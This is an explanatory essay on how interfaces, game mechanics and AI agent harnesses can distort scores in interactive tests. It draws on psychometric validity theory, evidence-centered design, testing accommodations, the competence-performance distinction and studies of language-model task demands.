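# How interfaces and game mechanics distort scores in interactive assessment of people and AI agents

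## What a score from an interactive task contains

An interactive assessment is a test in which the taker must operate something to show an ability, such as a simulated laboratory, a computer game, a drawing tool or a set of software commands. Schools, licensing boards and national testing programmes set such tests for people. AI developers and researchers set similar ones for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in a series of steps by using software. People interpret the score as a measure of a particular ability, such as understanding mechanics or repairing computer programs. That ability is the target skill, which specialists in mental measurement (psychometricians) call the construct. The interface is everything through which a taker perceives the task and acts on it. Because takers can show the target skill only through the interface, part of the score may reflect how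 well they handle the controls.

*Getting the First and Second Decimals Right*, by Rahimi, Almond and colleagues, describes a game of this kind, Physics Playground, which assesses middle-school pupils' understanding of physics. In its drawing levels, the player draws objects on the screen to make a green ball hit a red balloon. The software then identifies which simple machine, if any, the player has drawn. It counts a line as a pendulum only if the line touches the ball, has a pin fixing it to another object, turns through more than 20 degrees and has some rotational velocity. A pupil may see that a swinging weight would knock the ball across the gap and draw one, but put the pin in the wrong place. The line then falls, the ball doesn't move, and the log contains no pendulum. A pupil who doesn't understand the physics at all could produce the same log.

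Something similar can happen to an AI agent. Suppose an agent has to repair a bug. It reads the code, finds the faulty line and works out the right replacement. To change the file, it has to write an edit command that quotes the old line exactly and then gives the new one, but it leaves out two spaces at the start of the quotation. The software finds no matching line and rejects the command, so the agent scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the bug.

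The software that rejected the command is the harness, which some writers call a scaffold. A language model by itself only takes in text, and often images, and produces text; it cannot open a file or press a button. The harness connects the model to the task and supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. It sends the model the task and the current state of the environment, and the model writes a reply. The harness checks the reply for an action in the required syntax, carries it out and sends back the result. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

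The agent with the missing spaces failed because of the reply format, the syntax prescribed for its replies. An agent can also fail because of the observation format, the form in which it receives the state of its environment, such as a screenshot or structured text. A model may know which setting to change on a web page but misjudge the button's position in a screenshot, even though it could have picked the same button by name from a text listing.

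### Validity and its two threats

The usual vocabulary for these failures comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick's 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. Messick defines validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. Validity is therefore a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test. The misplaced pin is decent evidence that the pupil cannot yet finish this level of the game, but poor evidence that the pupil does not understand pendulums.

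Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and omits important parts of the target skill. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the test is too broad, so scores also differ for reasons outside that skill. He described much of this irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance", meaning that it is consistent across repeated tests. A pupil who is clumsy with a mouse on Monday will still be clumsy on Tuesday, so the effect on her score does not look like random error, and retesting does not remove it.

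Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Construct-irrelevant difficulty occurs when a feature outside the target skill makes the task harder for some takers. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers appear not to know the subject. Construct-irrelevant easiness lets some takers succeed without the skill because of an extraneous clue or chance familiarity with the material, as when a few takers already know the passage in a reading test well. In a game, long practice at similar games could have the same effect.

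Interactive tasks tend to reduce one threat to validity while increasing the other. Test takers don't build a machine in a multiple-choice test on mechanics, so the test may underrepresent the understanding of physics they would use in practice. A simulation lets them build one, but they also have to operate its controls. Wools, Molenaar and Hopster-den Otter (2019), in *The Validity of Technology Enhanced Assessments*, call such tasks double-edged because realism strengthens the inference from the test to real life but weakens the inference from what the test taker did to a trustworthy score. They also warn that the new item types might favour "digital natives". Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*, note that when pupils run a simulation several times before answering, how easy the interface is to learn and use can significantly affect their performance.

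### Which skills the score is about

Whether a demand is irrelevant depends on what the tester wants to conclude, and evidence-centered design is a method for deciding that before anyone builds the task. *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (Mislevy and Haertel, 2006) describes an assessment as an argument from what people do in a few particular situations to what they can do more generally. The designer writes down a claim about the taker, the evidence that would support it, and the features a task needs to elicit that evidence. In Physics Playground, one claim concerns potential energy. The task is a level in which the balloon hangs higher than the ball, and the evidence is that the player draws a lever or a springboard, which would give the ball the energy it needs to reach the balloon.

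The method then separates the focal knowledge and skills, which are those in the claim (the target skill), from the additional ones, which are whatever else the task requires. In the example, understanding energy is focal and drawing a line of the right shape with a mouse is additional. Mislevy and Haertel want designers to list the additional skills explicitly because a lack of any of them could also explain a poor performance. The designer may then keep each demand on purpose, remove it, or offer test takers a choice or an accommodation that avoids it.

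*Conditional Inferences Related to Focal and Additional Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities* (Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues, 2013) examines a genetics task in which pupils drag symbols into a grid on the screen. A pupil who understands inheritance may still fail the task because she has never used such an interface, cannot tell apart the colours that mark different genes, cannot physically drag the symbols, or does not read English well enough to follow the instructions.

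An additional skill does not distort scores if every taker has enough of it, and it becomes relevant if the claim changes to include it. Mislevy and colleagues observe that reading a passage aloud to the taker is a fair accommodation in a test of drawing inferences from the passage, but an unfair one if the test also covers decoding print. Messick conceded that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had named "mathematical power".

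A game mechanic is a rule or control through which the player acts, such as drawing a lever or aiming a shot. Games make it harder to separate the target skill from other influences on the score, because difficulty is part of their appeal. Rahimi and colleagues point out that game designers call a level difficult if anything makes it hard to finish, including extra obstacles, whereas psychometricians mean that the level demands more of the target skill. In *Psychometric Considerations in Game-Based Assessment*, Mislevy, Oranje and colleagues suggest asking whether a student can win without being good at what the game is supposed to teach, and whether a student can learn it but still not win.

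### Adding the parts

The simplest way to write all this down is as a sum:

X = T + I + E

X is the observed score, T the part due to the target skill, I the part due to the interface, and E random error, such as a lucky guess or a moment's distraction. I can be negative, for a taker whom the controls hold back, or positive, for one whom they help. If the random error is unrelated to the other two parts, the spread of scores across takers is

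Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(I) + 2 Cov(T, I) + Var(E)

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov the covariance, which is positive when takers with more of the target skill also tend to be better with the interface.

A consistent test can still mislead, and repeating it with the same interface doesn't remove the interface's effect on scores. Suppose that in a hypothetical test the target skill contributes 64 units of variance, the interface 16 and random error 20, with no covariance, for a total of 100. Reliability, the share of the variance that would recur if the same people took the test again, is 80 per cent, and a fifth of that recurring share comes from the interface. Having everyone take the test four times and averaging their results reduces the error variance to 5 and the total to 85. Reliability rises to 94 per cent, but the interface's share of the total also rises, from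 16 to almost 19 per cent.

If the pupils with the best physics teaching are also the ones with computers at home, the covariance is positive, and the scores of strong and weak pupils lie further apart than their knowledge of physics does. A covariance of 8 would raise the original total from 100 to 116. The covariance can also be negative, for example when the most knowledgeable professionals are the oldest and the least at ease with the software. A covariance of −8 would reduce the total to 84. In both cases, there is no single correct percentage of the score that comes from the interface, because the covariance term belongs to both parts.

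### Needing both

A sum fits many interactive tasks badly because it lets a taker make up for missing skill with good control, or the other way round. Rahimi and colleagues call this a compensatory relationship. The agent whose edit command was rejected for missing spaces could not have made up for them by understanding the bug better. It needed both the right fix and an acceptable command. A model in which success requires every component is called conjunctive.

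Mislevy and colleagues give a conjunctive model in which the additional skills work as hurdles. Slightly simplified, it reads

P = g + (1 − g) × H × f

P is the probability that the taker succeeds at a task, g is the probability of succeeding by chance, and f is the probability of success that an ordinary test model would assign from the taker's target skill and the task's difficulty. H is 1 if the taker clears every hurdle in the task and 0 if she misses any. When H is 0, P equals g whatever the taker knows, so her answer contains no information about the target skill. For example, on a four-option question with g at 0.25, a pupil whose f is 0.8 has an 85 per cent chance of success if she can work the interface and a 25 per cent chance if she cannot.

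Mislevy and colleagues mention that H need not be all or nothing, and that performance could fall away gradually as a taker drops further below what the task demands. That gives a useful worked case. Take two takers who would each solve 80 per cent of the problems if the controls gave no trouble. One operates the controls successfully on 95 per cent of problems and the other on 60 per cent. With no chance of guessing, the expected scores are

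0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

so two takers of equal skill finish 28 percentage points apart.

The multiplication that gives 48 per cent assumes that a taker is as likely to have trouble with the controls on problems she can solve as on problems she cannot. That may well be false. If the hardest problems also require the most elaborate drawing, many control failures will fall on problems she would have failed anyway, and the weaker operator could score as much as 60 per cent. If her control failures fall mostly on problems she can solve, she could score as little as 40 per cent.

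The 60 per cent also has to be a rate per problem, not per attempt. If the taker instead works the controls correctly on 60 per cent of attempts, and the task allows one retry whose outcome does not depend on the first attempt, she succeeds with the controls on 84 per cent of problems and scores about 67 per cent overall. The same model can therefore get very different scores on the same problems, depending on whether the harness returns an error message and lets it try again or ends the run at the first malformed command.

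Under the conjunctive model, bad controls lower the scores of skilled takers the most. For takers who could solve 80 per cent of the problems, the difference between good and poor control is 28 points; for those who could solve only 20 per cent, it is 7. A study that measured the interface effect on weak performers and treated it as a constant would therefore underestimate the effect on strong ones.

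### Losses that everyone shares, and losses that fall on some

If every test taker operates the controls successfully on 60 per cent of problems, two takers with the skill to solve 90 and 80 per cent will score 54 and 48. The scores rank them correctly, although the gap has narrowed from ten points to six. But a pass mark of 70, set to identify who can do the work, would fail both of these competent people. Similarly, if an awkward reply format makes every AI model lose the same fraction of its successes, the order of the leaderboard stays the same, but it would be wrong to conclude from the low scores that the models cannot repair a particular kind of bug.

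A uniform loss is also easy to miss because the standard term, construct-irrelevant variance, does not cover it. If the interface lowers every score by the same number of points, I is a constant and its variance is zero. Correlations with other tests do not reveal the loss either, because subtracting a constant from every score does not change them.

In 2017 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks the attainment of pupils in the United States, moved its mathematics and reading tests to digital devices. Bennett and colleagues report that the programme assigned pupils at random to paper or computer, mostly within the same school. Computer scores were lower in both grades tested, and the drop was larger among fourth-graders than among eighth-graders. Psychometricians call such a difference between media a mode effect. After a single adjustment matched the national average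 and spread of the computer scores to those on paper, the results for the main demographic groups, the states and the large cities also agreed closely, with very few exceptions. This is good evidence that the loss was nearly even across groups within a grade, but not that individual pupils lost equally, because a state's average can combine pupils who lost nothing with pupils who lost a great deal.

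When the loss differs between takers, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose a third taker joins the two who can each solve 80 per cent of the problems. She can solve only 60 per cent but handles the controls as well as the better operator, so she scores 57 and finishes nine points ahead of the weaker operator, who is considerably more skilled at the problems. If the takers who lose the most belong disproportionately to one group, the test is biased against that group. Messick identified this as the main thing analysts look for when they test for differential item functioning, which means that takers of equal target skill from different groups have different chances of success on an item. A gap between group averages does not by itself establish such bias, as Rahimi and colleagues stress, because the groups may differ in what they have had the chance to learn.

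As Mislevy and colleagues note, a wrong answer caused by the controls looks the same in the data as one caused by ignorance. The skilled but clumsy taker's 48 per cent is almost exactly what a taker with 50 per cent skill and good control would get. To tell the two causes apart, an investigator needs further evidence, such as a separate measure of control or a second set of results from a different interface.

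## The case for keeping the interface out of the score

Universities use test scores to admit students, licensing boards use them to certify nurses and electricians, and some employers use them to hire. Suppose the entrance test for a statistics course is a game, and the university rejects the better of two statisticians because only the other one grew up with a games console. People who want to keep the interface out of the score object that she had no fair chance and that the university drew a false conclusion about her ability in statistics.

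Rahimi and colleagues argue that if skill with a mouse affects scores on a mathematics test, both the fairness and the validity of the test are in doubt. They say the same of a literature exam when the teachers at one school find out in advance which Shakespeare play will come up, because their pupils do better for a reason unrelated to how much they have learned. A pupil who has the test's simulation software at home has a similar advantage. Other pupils may be unable to take a test at all, as when it requires a computer and an internet connection in a remote village that has neither.

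American testing organisations include this view in their professional rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. *Educational Measurement* (2026) explains that the overarching fairness standard is to design the whole testing process to minimise construct-irrelevant variance. A separate group of standards covers accommodations, changes that remove irrelevant barriers for particular test takers. Poe (2024), a researcher in writing studies, quotes a definition of fairness as "comparable validity for all relevant groups". By that definition, a mathematics score of 70 should mean the same for a pupil with a hand tremor as for one without.

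### Irrelevant variance when the stakes are high

Haladyna and Downing (2004), in *Construct-Irrelevant Variance in High-Stakes Testing*, discuss tests with serious consequences for pupils, teachers and schools. They distinguish two kinds of achievement that these tests measure: command of a domain of knowledge and skills, and cognitive abilities developed through learning. Irrelevant variance threatens both in different ways, so they want testers to understand its sources before anyone uses the scores for high-stakes decisions.

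When a simulated laboratory tests whether someone can carry out a titration, the tester can check the required skills against a syllabus and see that dragging a virtual flask is not among them. Scientific reasoning has no such list, so a tester can more easily mistake skill at exploring software for part of it.

*A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* (Zhai, Haudek and colleagues, 2021) draws on Haladyna and Downing to list four sources of irrelevant variance: test preparation, test development and administration, scoring, and cheating. All four can affect interactive tests. Some schools might rehearse their pupils in the simulation while others don't. Screens might be smaller at one test centre than at another, and *An investigation into the impact of screen design on computer based assessments* cites earlier studies that linked irrelevant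 variance to screen size, resolution and scrolling. The scoring software might misread an untidy drawing, or someone might share a recording of the winning moves.

Features that a designer regards as interchangeable can affect scores considerably. Zhai and colleagues had 187 American science teachers analyse video clips of other teachers' lessons, using three different lessons to test the same skills. When the teachers analysed pupils' thinking, the choice of lesson produced substantial irrelevant variance in their scores, but differences in the raters' severity did not. When they analysed how the teacher in the clip responded to pupils, both the lesson and the raters' severity did. The study tested video clips rather than interfaces, but its results are a reason to check such features one by one instead of assuming that they are harmless.

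### Supporting a skill the score makes no claim about

The traditional way to be fair is to give everyone the same test under the same conditions. In *A “Conditional” Sense of Fairness in Assessment*, Mislevy and colleagues accept that this removes some irrelevant advantages, but argue that it can also make a test less fair because "equivalent surface conditions may not provide equivalent evidence about examinees". For example, a small-print exam gives much poorer evidence about a pupil who can't read small print. They propose matching test takers with planned variations of the test, so that each person faces as few irrelevant demands as possible.

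Advocates of universal design want designers to plan from the start for everyone who may take a test, instead of adapting a finished one. When a test requires skills that its score isn't meant to measure, the designer can support those skills or replace them with others without changing what the score means. Smarter Balanced's *Test Fairness*, which describes a set of American school tests, treats designing these supports as part of developing the test content.

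A hypothetical simulation tests whether pupils can plan an experiment. The pupil reads instructions that pose a problem about growing plants, sets sliders for light, water and temperature, runs trials and draws a conclusion. A high score is meant to show that the pupil can isolate a cause by changing one variable at a time.

The tester first lists the additional skills, here reading the instructions and moving the sliders. One pupil, who has dyslexia, could plan a sound experiment for 80 per cent of the problems but misreads the instructions for half of all the problems. If her misreadings fall evenly on the problems she could and couldn't solve, she scores 40 per cent. When the tester lets the computer read the instructions aloud and changes nothing else, the pupil understands 95 per cent of them and scores 76 per cent. She still has to decide which slider to move, so the new score supports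 the original claim better than the old one did.

The tester should also check that the support doesn't help pupils plan. A second pupil reads just as poorly but could plan a sound experiment for only 20 per cent of the problems. With the support, his score rises only from 10 to 19, because he still has to plan the experiments himself. Fluent readers should gain almost nothing. If they gained a lot, the tester should suspect that the recording contained a hint, perhaps because the speaker stressed the important word.

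If the claim were instead about following a written laboratory protocol, reading would be part of the target skill, and the same score of 76 would measure only how well she follows spoken instructions.

A badly chosen support can remove the need for the target skill even under the original claim. To help a pupil with a hand tremor, the software might lock every slider except the first one he touches, so that he can't knock the others by accident. But the lock also forces him to change only one variable at a time, and the tester wanted to find out whether he would choose to do that. Larger sliders, or boxes for typing the numbers, would make the movement easier and leave the decision to him.

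Real cases are harder because testers may disagree about the claim. In a chapter for the OECD, Sabatini, Hu and colleagues give the example of whether reading counts as a prerequisite for writing. They add that letting test takers decide whether to switch on tools such as text-to-speech can create unequal conditions.

Practice often falls short of the principle as well. *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025), a set of course slides from the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), lists several failings: many supposed accommodations are really comfort measures, testing organisations often do too little research on the effects of accommodations, and the people who grant them often overlook validity. The argument for universal design depends on somebody doing the analysis for each claim, and these failings suggest that people often skip it.

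### Competence and performance

The corresponding argument about machines comes from research on infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who carelessly says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge.

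Babies drop their favourite toys, perhaps because they don't know that things fall, or perhaps because they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a test that needed only the eyes. They showed infants some objects resting on a surface and others floating in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, so the vocal tract was no longer a good explanation for why chimpanzees don't learn language.

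Firestone wants researchers to take the same care before they conclude that a machine lacks a human ability. They can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Image classifiers, for example, have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict, so the restricted replies explain at least part of why the classifiers seemed to see nothing like people do.

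Another failure survived this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, and the pictures were simple. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, but concedes that a more accommodating test might still overturn this conclusion. The finding concerns networks from 2018 and is weak evidence about current models.

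Comparisons between people and machines should score both by the same rules. Buckner (2019) argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics tend to score machines against an inflated picture of human competence. Excusing a person's mouse slips while counting a machine's misplaced clicks is as unfair as doing the reverse.

### Task demands in language models

Developmental psychologists call the extra challenges in a test "task demands", and these can hide more of a young child's ability than an older one's. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands also hide more of the ability of weaker language models than of stronger ones. They used 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All were base models, which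 predict text and have had no further training as assistants.

Hu and Frank varied the test method in two ways. First, they compared having a model write an answer with having it choose between given answers. One problem asks for the price of a coat when a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, and the correct one is $1.50. In one version, the model had to write the answer. In the other, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers and counted a success if the correct one was more probable. They made a similar comparison with puzzles in which the model continues a pattern of digits.

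They also compared asking a model about language with measuring its probabilities directly. In the grammar test, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and the less demanding one was to check whether it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For word prediction, they compared the probability a model gave the correct last word of a passage with and without an explicit question about which word came next.

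The less demanding method generally produced better results, and its advantage tended to be smaller in larger models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for the digit patterns, word prediction and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for problems like the coat and chair. In several of the tests, though, the advantage hardly changed with size within the Pythia family of models. Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. In both tests, the less demanding method revealed ability earlier in training.

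Comparing asking with measuring gives better evidence than comparing choosing with producing. A model that knows nothing can pick the right answer from a short list by luck but will almost never produce it by luck, so a weak model could show a large gap between choosing and producing without any hidden ability. In the coat-and-chair problems, the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers to both, so their preference is little evidence of careful reflection. The grammar test avoids the problem of luck because guessing scores 50 per cent under either method.

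Other research is mixed. Hu and Levy (2023), using three prompts in English and Chinese, found that asking models about language could miss knowledge that their probabilities revealed, although they did not examine the effect of model size. West and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that a range of models did better at producing answers than at choosing them. Hu and Frank suggest that the wrong options in that study may have been unusually hard to reject, because its designers chose them to be. If so, the demands of multiple choice depend on the options.

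Hu and Frank ran their experiments in March 2024 on models much weaker than today's. None of the tasks involved tools or a series of actions, so the results can't show how much an awkward edit command lowers a current agent's score.

### Can anyone observe a skill without an interface?

The main objection to this position is that nobody has observed competence without performance. An infant's stare is also a response, and reading a model's probabilities is another way to get an answer from it. A pupil who doesn't use a mouse still needs a keyboard, a pen or a voice. Firestone acknowledges that the theoretical status of the distinction between competence and performance is still debated, and Hu and Frank say that their notion of a task demand is informal.

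A defender can accept all of this and still try to make a claim depend less on any one interface. Suppose an agent has the skill to fix 80 per cent of a set of bugs, but it loses half of those fixes with one edit format and 30 per cent with another, so it scores 40 per cent with the first and 56 per cent with the second. If the two formats fail independently, the agent fixes 68 per cent of the bugs with at least one of them. An investigator who doesn't know the true figure can then conclude that the agent can fix at least 68 per cent, provided that none of the fixes were lucky.

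That improves on 40 but is still short of 80. If the first format works only on bugs where the second works too, the combined figure is no better than 56. And if both formats share a demand, such as understanding instructions in English, comparing them won't show how much that demand lowers scores. A success that isn't due to luck or hints shows that the taker has the skill, but after a failure it is still possible that another interface would have helped. Each further interface that makes no difference, like sign language for Nim, makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

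Anyone who wants to keep the interface out of the score also has to decide when to stop removing demands from the test. Hu and Frank let a model choose between supplied answers, so it had to recognise the correct one instead of finding it. Whether that simplification is fair depends on what the score is meant to show, which sometimes includes skill with the controls. An employer who needs drawings made in a particular design program has good reason to test applicants in that program. The case for excluding the interface is much stronger for an algebra exam, because a university has little reason to care whether applicants write or type their answers.

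## The case for counting the interface as part of what is tested

Some testers count skill with a computer as part of a school subject, much as an employer may count skill with a design program as part of a job. Pupils now write, look things up and analyse data on computers, so a paper test omits part of what they have learned to do. A more radical position from language testing is that nobody has an ability apart from the situations in which they use it. AI researchers have recently made a related argument about models and the harnesses they run in.

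### Working on a computer as part of the skill

Testing programmes have moved to computers partly to save time and money, but Bennett and colleagues also give two reasons that concern what a test measures. One is that people should take tests in the medium in which they learn and work, because otherwise the tests may become irrelevant to them. The other is that paper tests can't measure some skills, such as reading linked web pages or searching for information and combining it. In Messick's terms, a paper test of these skills would underrepresent the construct.

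Bennett and colleagues give writing on a computer as an example of a new target skill. In 2011 the National Assessment of Educational Progress had pupils write their essays on laptops, under a new definition of what the test covered. It didn't try to compare the results with those of earlier years, though it later did so in mathematics and reading. Nobody could therefore use the new writing test to find out whether pupils wrote better than their predecessors had on paper. Bennett and colleagues think losing that comparison is sometimes worthwhile, because too much concern for comparable scores can hold back better tests.

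The term construct fidelity describes how closely the thinking that an item calls for matches the target skill. It covers both whether the problem resembles those that practitioners face and whether the test taker responds as a practitioner would. In Fish Farm, a task from the OECD's 2015 tests of 15-year-olds, pupils design a sustainable farm by dragging organisms into tanks. A paper version could show the same tanks with labels, but on screen a pupil can try an arrangement, inspect it and change it, much as a scientist revises a model.

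The licensing examination for doctors in the United States includes simulated patients whose condition changes as the case goes on. The examinee types in the laboratory tests and treatments she wants instead of choosing from a list, so she has to think of the right ones herself, as she would on a ward. The simulation has no picture of the patient, and she carries out the physical examination by ticking boxes. It therefore closely resembles a doctor's decision-making but not her hands-on work.

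The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that a developer sells to operate office software. If the customer's accounting program can be used only through a screen designed for people, the agent has to find the right button in a screenshot. An agent that misreads the screenshot has failed at something the developer claims it can do. A test that supplied a text list of the buttons would leave out part of the work and might overstate how useful the agent will be to the customer.

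### Which demands belong to the work?

A designer could use this argument to excuse almost any interface. Suppose a simulated laboratory has a slider so small that pupils keep missing it. The designer could answer that scientists use computers, and that pupils who can't manage a slider aren't ready for modern science.

The reply is to compare each demand of the interface with the work that the test score is meant to reflect. Scientists use computers, but their work rarely depends on hitting a tiny slider, so that demand comes from the test. Many interactive features would fail this comparison. Bennett and colleagues cite a review in which Russell and Moncaleano judged that most uses of drag-and-drop in computer tests did not increase construct fidelity.

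A skill may include working on a computer without including working on an unfamiliar one. A pupil might type 40 words a minute on her own laptop and 25 on a test centre's. If the test is meant to show that she can write on a computer, her own laptop gives better evidence. For this reason, Bennett and colleagues suggest that letting people use their own equipment might make some complex tests fairer. The tester would still have to set minimum equipment requirements and design tasks that work equally well on every permitted device, or pupils with larger screens would have an advantage.

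When the software used at work is bad, a tester can defend copying it only by making a narrow claim about performance with that software. If a hospital's record system hides patients' allergies behind three menus, a test that copies the system may predict quite well which nurses will make mistakes there. But it is much weaker evidence of who would be a good nurse elsewhere, and it goes out of date when the hospital replaces the system.

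### Ability in a person and a context

An argument from language testing goes further. Most language testers used Lyle Bachman's model, in which a speaker has knowledge of a language and a capacity to use that knowledge in context. In *Second language interaction*, Chalhoub-Deville (2003) objected that this model treats interaction as happening inside one individual. She argued that a person's ability and the features of the situation change each other, and she called what a language test measures "ability – in language user – in context".

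Suppose an oral English exam asks learners to plan a trip in pairs. With a patient partner, one learner speaks in full sentences, and the partner asks her more interesting questions in response. With a partner who interrupts, she gives one-word answers and the conversation stalls. On Chalhoub-Deville's view, each conversation helped produce the ability the examiner heard. The applied linguist Richard Young similarly holds that interactional competence is not something one person can carry into every conversation. A traditional tester would instead conclude that the learner has a certain level of English and that the second partner hid it.

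*A case for the use of the ability-in language user-in context orientation* (2017) extends this view to games. It contrasts interdependent interaction, in which person and task are separate but related, with reciprocal interaction, in which they are inseparable and change each other over time. In the sum X = T + I + E, T is the part of the score due to the target skill. If the interaction is interdependent, a tester can add a term for how well a particular person and task suit each other, but if it is reciprocal, T is undefined until someone specifies the task.

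The paper therefore criticises evidence-centered design, the method of planning a test around an explicit claim, for treating tasks as a "necessary evil". A designer who follows the method uses tasks to measure something inside the student, then makes a claim that doesn't mention the tasks. The alternative is to keep the task in the claim, so that an examiner would report that the learner can plan a trip in English with a patient partner, not simply that she speaks good English.

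One of the paper's examples is Zoo U, a game that Craig and colleagues used to assess the social skills of fourth- and fifth-graders in Japan and the United States. They expected the two groups to perform differently because the cultures have different ideas of good social skills, such as subtle or direct communication, and the results confirmed this. They recommended revising the scoring and the definition of the target skill when a game is used in a different culture. A culture-free social skill is hard to imagine, which is a problem for any tester who regards culture as interference and looks for culture-free tasks instead.

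### Mislevy's sociocognitive account

Mislevy, who developed evidence-centered design with colleagues, accepts much of this. *Sociocognitive and Argumentation Perspectives on Psychometric Modeling in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2025) describes three layers. The top layer contains patterns of language, culture and subject matter that many people share, such as the way a bar chart represents quantities. The bottom layer contains the mental resources that each person has built up from encountering such patterns. The middle layer contains the activities, including tests, in which people use these resources to recognise what is going on and decide what to do.

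None of the layers contains a quantity called "systems thinking" that one student has more of than another. Psychometricians often write such a quantity as θ and estimate it from people's answers. For Mislevy, θ belongs to the analyst's model, where it summarises regularities in what people do across a set of situations. It can help predict what they will do in similar situations, but it isn't a fixed attribute of the student.

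His main example is the game *SimCityEDU: Pollution Challenge!*, which assesses systems thinking. In one mission, the player, as mayor of Jackson City, has to reduce air pollution while increasing the number of jobs. Mislevy and colleagues report that beginners typically bulldoze the coal-fired power stations, which causes power cuts, and then factories close and jobs disappear. Better players build solar and wind power first. But the player also has to switch between different views of the city and know that "simoleons" are the game's money. If she has trouble with the interface, the game will produce no evidence of her systems thinking.

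Mislevy therefore still separates the target skill from the other demands, but he treats that separation as part of the tester's argument rather than a feature of the student.

Mislevy and colleagues review science tests from the 1990s in which Shavelson and his co-workers had pupils carry out closely parallel investigations, one into the strength of paper towels and another into whether sow bugs prefer light or damp places. Pupils' performance varied substantially between the investigations, and even between hands-on and simulated versions of the same one. Chalhoub-Deville's view predicts this, but so does the more ordinary theory that pupils have a stable skill and each task adds large effects of its own, which would average out over many tasks. The results are a good reason not to generalise from one task, but they don't show which theory is right.

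### Comparing people whose contexts differ

A university choosing between applicants wants to know how they will do on its courses, not just how they did in the test. Chalhoub-Deville accepts that if ability is tied to a particular situation, any inference from that situation to others is questionable. Games make the problem worse because players choose their own paths, so two applicants may face quite different tasks.

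*A case for the use of the ability-in language user-in context orientation* considers several remedies. Testers could report scores only for groups, or compare only players who took the same path through the game, but neither is much use for admissions. They could also test many variations of each task in advance to learn how hard each one is for different kinds of people. Computerised adaptive tests, which select questions to suit each taker, already depend on such trials, but the paper concedes that they might be an unreasonable burden on game designers.

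Mislevy and colleagues offer a more practical reply, which is to make test-takers' contexts more alike before testing them. Pupils who play the Jackson City mission also have lessons on systems and practise diagramming causes and effects, and the game offers help when it detects problems. By the end of a course, pupils know the game's interface and what they are expected to do in it, so the game might reasonably count towards a grade. Mislevy and colleagues are much more doubtful about using such games in high-stakes state tests not directly connected to what pupils have been studying. They consider it an empirical question whether a score holds for other situations.

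The 2017 paper also weakens its own position by conceding that familiarity with computers is "simply" a confounding variable, which testers should separate from the interactions that interest them. If person and situation are inseparable, it isn't clear why this part of the situation should be separable from the rest. The obvious answer is that the tester didn't intend to make a claim about computer familiarity, which is how evidence-centered design decides what is irrelevant. The paper admits that it is difficult to distinguish the interesting interactions from the confounding ones.

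### One score for a model and its harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model and its harness jointly produce every agent's score, although published results usually credit the model alone. The model depends on the harness for its instructions, its record of earlier steps and any error messages. Suppose a harness shortens the record of a long task and drops the instruction not to alter the database. If the agent then alters the database, the change counts as the model's mistake, even though the model no longer had the instruction.

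Zhang and colleagues use terms from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback. The harness is the controller, and three of its properties affect how reliable a long run is. Stability means that the agent, on average, doesn't move further from its goal. Context drift is how far the text in the model's context has moved from the original task. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and a correction reaching the model. If the harness detects a failed test at step 10 but doesn't report it until step 15, the model spends five steps building on a mistake.

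The paper claims that none of these is a property of the model, which seems too strong. Two models may receive the same error message from the same harness, and one may correct its command while the other repeats it, so stability depends on both the model and the harness. This supports the claim that the score is a joint product of the two, but not the paper's bolder thesis that the harness often matters more than the model in long tasks when the models are of similar ability. That thesis has to be tested by measurement, and the paper's experiment supports it for three models on one set of coding tasks.

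According to Zhang and colleagues, people interpret the same score in three incompatible ways. Suppose an agent repairs 70 per cent of the bugs in a benchmark. A researcher comparing published papers treats the score as a property of the model. Someone following the field's progress treats it as a property of the benchmark, meaning that AI has now solved 70 per cent of it. A buyer treats it as a property of the whole agent. If last year's agent scored 60 and the new one has both a new model and a new harness, the buyer can credit the agent with a ten-point improvement whichever part caused it. A researcher who credits the model could be wrong about all ten points, because the new harness may have caused them.

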